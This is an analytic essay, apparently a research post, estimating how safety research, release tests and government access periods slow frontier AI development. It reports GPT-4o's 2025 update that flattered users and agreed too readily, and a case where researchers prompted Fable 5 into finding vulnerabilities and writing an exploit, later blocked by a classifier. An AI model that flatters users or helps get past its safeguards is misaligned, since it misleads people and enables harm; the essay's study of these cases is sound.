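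The extra researchers might also be more useful in safety than they were before. They were adding nothing because others had already taken every task that could be done separately. Safety research has its own tasks, such as looking for ways to defeat a monitoring system, and a developer that has put few agents on them probably has many left to assign. Safety research will eventually run out of separate tasks too, and Soares would expect alignment theory to have few of them.

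Safety work can't count on getting AI agents that capabilities research doesn't need today. Trammell thinks raw inputs have usually been the tighter limit, and the high price of chips in 2026 suggests that developers still have good uses for more of them. A developer with surplus agents would also soon notice, and could use their chips to serve customers or train a larger model. Safety would then compete with those uses, even though it no longer competed with research.

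A ceiling is also unlikely to be as sharp as it is in the model. As the number of agents neared the limit, they would probably duplicate one another's work more often, so the last tenth of them would still add a little. A developer would therefore see a low exponent before it saw an exponent of zero.

### Varying the number of agents

Researchers could measure that exponent directly with AI agents, which is much harder with people. Trammell, who describes the question as barely studied, proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. The experiment would show at what group size the agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Because every group starts from the same point, researchers could separate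 the losses from working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which has not been possible with decades of economic data.

The results would make it easy to calculate how much research a developer would lose by moving some of its agents to safety. Suppose 900 agents achieve 98 percent of what 1,000 achieve. The exponent on the number of agents is then ln 0.98 / ln 0.9, or 0.19, and a developer could move a tenth of its agents and lose only 2 percent of its research output. Under Greenblatt's square-root penalty, 900 agents would achieve about 95 percent. The experimenters would have to give every group the same chips for running experiments, or they would measure the combined value of agents and experiments.

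METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a similar design but varied the model instead of the number of agents. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

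This was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, so it may not predict the effect on research where people have to choose the problem. But it shows how easily better models could hide the slowdown from giving safety a share of people and compute. A team that lost a tenth of its people in the same month that it switched to Fable 5 would finish such a task much sooner than before. It might conclude that losing them hadn't slowed it down, even though it would have finished sooner still with everyone.

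### What a month is worth when progress is faster

A developer delayed by a month loses the progress it would have made in that month. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since 2024. At that pace, a month's delay loses a little over one point, and at twice that pace it loses more than two. Anything that takes a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for equipment to be delivered, therefore loses a developer more progress as research speeds up.

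The lag from a constant safety share can behave the same way. If inputs triple every year, a developer that gives a tenth of them to safety ends up about 35 days behind. Suppose better models then double what every remaining researcher and chip can do. The developer's remaining inputs still match what it would otherwise have had 35 days earlier, and it gets each better model 35 days later, so it stays 35 days behind on the same path. But it now makes as much progress in 35 days as it used to make in 70.

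The result is different if the pace of progress doubles because R&D compute grows faster. If that compute grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, the developer would make up its missing tenth in about 18 days instead of 35. But progress would be twice as fast, so the developer would lose roughly as much of it as before. Tadepalli attributes part of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in R&D compute. This kind of acceleration can't continue for long, because R&D compute can grow faster than a company's total compute only until R&D uses all the company's chips.

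If a developer's people and compute don't grow, putting a share of them into safety lengthens each piece of work by a percentage of its duration, so the delay is shorter when research is faster. With AI doing the research, a 10 percent cut in compute added 34 to 37 days to a year's worth of progress. If better models let the developer do the same work in six months, the cut adds about half as many days.

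Faster progress can also make a given lag long enough to lose a company its lead. A sole leader two index points ahead of an unaffected rival has a lead of about 52 days at the old pace, which is longer than the 35-day lag. If both companies progress twice as fast and the gap stays at two points, the lead is 26 days. The same safety share would then put the leader behind its rival and delay the frontier by 26 days instead of 35.

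## When does safety work hold up a release, and when does it save time?

The delays calculated so far come from moving people and chips out of capability research. A test that must finish before a release needs few people or chips, so how much it slows progress depends on how much other work stops while it runs.

Most safety research doesn't hold up releases. A team that spends a year studying how models represent deception takes staff and chips from other work, but no launch depends on what the team finds in a particular week. A release test is different because the release can't go ahead without it, so a delay in even a small test delays the release.

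### Why a short test can cost more than a large team

In the 38-week schedule, moving a tenth of all staff and chips to safety delays the model by about 3.6 weeks, and adding a four-week test delays it by four weeks. If all capability work stops during the test, the developer loses four weeks of progress, however few people run it.

A test of fixed length slows progress more when models come out more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the upgraded Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, 12 weeks later. A developer that stopped for a four-week test after every 12 weeks of work would work only three quarters of the time. With the exponent of 0.78 from the estimate for a tenfold cut in compute, that would slow progress as much as permanently giving safety 31 percent of R&D compute.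 If the developer worked for 38 weeks between stops, the equivalent share would be 12 percent.

No frontier developer is known to stop all capability work while it tests a model. Researchers can run experiments for the next model, and the chips that trained the one being tested can be used for something else. If half of the people and chips can be moved to other useful capability work, a four-week wait delays progress by about 1.7 weeks, according to the same formula. If only the launch team has to wait, research loses almost no time.

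### Waiting to release and waiting to use

A delayed public release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the developer's own staff can use the model in the meantime. Research slows only if the developer also withholds the model from its staff or delays the next training run until safety testing is finished.

Even then, researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new one would make research 1.2 times as fast, and the developer tests it for four weeks before letting anyone use it. In those four weeks, researchers do what would have taken them 3.3 weeks with the new model, so the wait sets them back about five days. The same wait sets them back further if the improvement is larger. In METR's pilot, participants with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with Claude Opus 4.6. If that result held for research in general, a four-week wait for an improvement that large would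 set researchers back about 12 days.

A test slows development more if the next training run has to wait for it, since the chips set aside for that run may have nothing as useful to do in the meantime. But a developer would have good reason to wait if it wanted to know whether its current training methods produce dangerous behaviour before using them on a larger scale.

### Lost revenue, user data and investment

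A late release can still slow research indirectly by reducing the money available for staff and chips. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 20 percent. Releasing it a month late loses about 1.7 percent of a year's revenue. If that left the company with 1.7 percent fewer staff and chips, and both would otherwise triple each year, its research would fall about six days behind. The real delay should be shorter, because the company keeps the chips it already has and can borrow or raise money to cover the lost revenue.

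The loss could be larger if customers leave for a rival. According to The Decoder's count, a model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index typically stays there for about seven weeks, so a month's delay could use up more than half the time a new model would be the best one on sale.

A late release also delays what a developer learns from users. Their ratings can go into training, and their complaints show where a model fails. The developer still gets data from its older models and its own staff, so it misses only information specific to the new model. Nobody appears to have measured how much that information is worth, and some of it concerns safety. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but within three days of launch the US government had learned of another way around them.

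Impressive products also attract investment. ChatGPT, the most influential AI product so far, is the extreme example. In the comments on his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano guessed that human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Delaying an ordinary model by a month should matter much less.

### How long have releases waited?

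OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for safety testing. The company also used those months to train the model to behave better. Development continued in the meantime. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on GPT-4 by February 2023. How much OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 in their own work is not public, but it was a far weaker research tool than current models, so they would have lost little by waiting for it.

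By April 2025, OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). City AM's account of the same report adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, which one of them called "reckless". Neither account mentions any interruption to OpenAI's research. Automated tests may explain part of the change, but a fall from six months to a few days suggests that the length of testing was largely OpenAI's choice. Estimates of how long "necessary" testing takes should allow for that.

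President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, then gave developers a reason to delay releases. It called for a voluntary framework under which they give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had allowed up to 90 days for this access, and the final order reduced this to 30 after companies argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

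The order's 30-day period could delay the public release by more than 30 days or not at all. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", so the public could wait longer if those partners get the model first. It might add no delay if the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests. The order doesn't restrict training or internal use, and it rules out using this part of the text to create a mandatory licence.

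It is less clear how the framework works in practice. The government reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unknown which models the framework covered.

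Before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The broad release came on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), so most customers waited 13 days. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend against cyberattacks. It also said it had spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. There are no reports that OpenAI paused its research during the preview, and a limit on outside customers would have given it no reason to.

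### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The hold on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did apply inside the company. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for every customer. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

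Anthropic does not appear to have said whether its American researchers kept using the two models, or how the order affected its research. Its older models remained available to everyone. In early July, Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, next to the news of Fable 5's return. Fable 5.1 came out two months later. So development continued, though not necessarily at full speed.

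A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss was small. Suppose half of Anthropic's researchers lost access for all 19 days, and that Fable 5 would have made them 1.2 times as fast as the older models did. Those researchers would have lost about a sixth of their output, which is less than two days of work when averaged across all researchers. The guess of one half could be far off, but even if every researcher had lost access, the average loss would be about three days. A similar order covering all of a company's models would be much more serious, especially if AI was doing most of the research.

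### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Safety work can also lead to new capabilities sooner. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and others developed the method at OpenAI partly as a foundation for harder alignment research. OpenAI then used it in making InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

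In his essay, Christiano argued that RLHF research had a small effect on capabilities. He said imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers written by people, worked nearly as well at the time, and companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway because it was useful. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should generally be small, because they are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, and because the field already gets diminishing returns from adding people.

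He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have delayed powerful AI by less than that, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed what it could do.

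Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. (He left out Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.)

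Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue.

The available comparisons don't settle how much RLHF helps make a model commercially useful. The main difference between two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, was that only the second used RLHF in the full sense. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement, but the second model may also have learned from better data. Habryka pointed to the early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. His evidence for how Microsoft trained it was another forum user's guess. Character.AI's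 chatbots, by contrast, were popular and apparently relied on prompts and examples of dialogue, although they may have used RLHF too.

The disagreement shrank when the two men used numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up human-level AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building it. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which none of these figures include.

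All of these are informal guesses about the effect of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of ChatGPT. If RLHF deserves between a tenth and a half of the credit, its share of even Habryka's higher estimate is about two days to five weeks. The top of that range is about equal to the 35-day lag for a developer that gives a tenth of its inputs to safety, though RLHF affected the whole field and the lag applies to one company. RLHF is also a poor guide to safety work in general. People discuss it because it proved unusually useful commercially, and most interpretability studies and tests for dangerous abilities have had no comparable effect.

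### Do small accelerations compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that Christiano's reasoning misses how early gains compound, so that if progress is exponential, a slightly earlier start leads to much larger effects later. It also argued that others probably wouldn't have found the same improvements soon. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step, took a few years to spread beyond a small group of users of the text game AI Dungeon.

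The second point is reasonable, but commenters showed that the first is wrong for the exponential curve in the essay. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery makes today's models 1 percent more capable. Without the discovery, that gain would have taken about five days. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days early, so the time saved stays the same even as the absolute gap in capability grows.

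If the speed of progress depends only on the level of capability already reached, the discovery saves exactly the time that the skipped stretch of the curve would have taken. This holds even when progress is faster than exponential, although one commenter suggested it might not. If chips and staff keep growing regardless of capability, as in Gan's model, the saving shrinks, because the field would have covered the same ground faster later.

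Another reply defended the essay with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money stays the same percentage of the total. An early gain saves more and more time only if it raises the growth rate, for example by convincing investors to put more money into AI every year than they otherwise would. Habryka's worry about ChatGPT and the race between companies is therefore stronger than the general argument about compounding.

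### When testing saves time

A safety test saves time if it catches a problem that would have taken longer to fix later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that its standard tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then had to replace the update, investigate the failure and change its release process. It did not publish how many days of work this took, but a test for flattery would probably have taken hours.

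A test saves time on average if the chance that it catches a problem, multiplied by the days of delay the problem would cause, exceeds the length of the test. A one-day test with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a 20-day setback saves two days on average for the one it takes. A four-week test with the same chance would have to prevent a setback of more than 280 days to save time. Long tests are therefore hard to justify as a way to go faster, and the reason to run them is to prevent the harm that a dangerous model could do.

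The withdrawal of Fable 5 is weaker evidence that more testing would have saved time. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

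That classifier might have prevented the withdrawal if Anthropic had trained it before launch. But the company says it is probably impossible to make a model that nobody can trick, so even if testers had fixed this weakness, the government could have objected to the next one. Anthropic's other response may do more to prevent similar delays. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is, based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If a company and a government agree on the scale in advance, they have less to argue about when somebody reports a problem.

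### What can start earlier

Much of the work behind a release test doesn't need the finished model.

| Task | Can it run alongside development? | What starting earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Yes | Results may be ready for this model instead of the next |
| Writing tests and training classifiers | Mostly, using earlier versions of the model | Removes most of this work from the final wait |
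| Attacking the safeguards | Partly | Exposes common weaknesses before the final version exists |
| Government access | Partly, if officials accept a nearly finished version | Lets the government's tests overlap with the company's |
| Final tests of the finished model | No | Leaves fewer things to check |
| Fixing a problem and testing again | No | Leaves fewer problems to fix |

Suppose the four weeks of testing in the 38-week schedule consist of one week writing tests, one week training classifiers and two weeks testing the finished model. If the developer writes the tests and trains the classifiers during the eight weeks of post-training, the model is ready two weeks sooner. The safety team does the same amount of work, so its share of staff and compute over the whole project doesn't change.

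Adding people speeds up some of the remaining work. For example, 100 people can do 4,000 hours of attacks on a model's safeguards in a 40-hour week, and AI agents can do some of this work faster. But if the attackers find a serious weakness, they have to wait for a fix before they can test it, and several rounds of this take time however many attackers there are.

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved researchers and engineers from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyberattacks. This probably shortened the wait for release, but it left other projects with fewer people and little time to plan for the change. Brooks observed that newcomers to a late project also need training, so a developer that expects to need a larger safeguards team would do better to build it months ahead.

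Starting safety work early has limits, because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training. A test of an earlier version might miss an ability that the final version has, and a classifier that worked on the old version might fail on the new one. The developer therefore still has to repeat the most important tests at the end.

Some safety questions also come up only once a new model exists. If it behaves deceptively in a way its predecessors didn't, researchers may want to understand that behaviour before they train anything more capable. Carlsmith argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage of development to make the next stage safe, even if AI systems do most of the work. A leading developer can take that time without falling behind by using up its advantage over rivals, which he calls "burning a lead". With a lead of 52 days, it could stop for about seven weeks, provided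 it had not already used the lead for something else.
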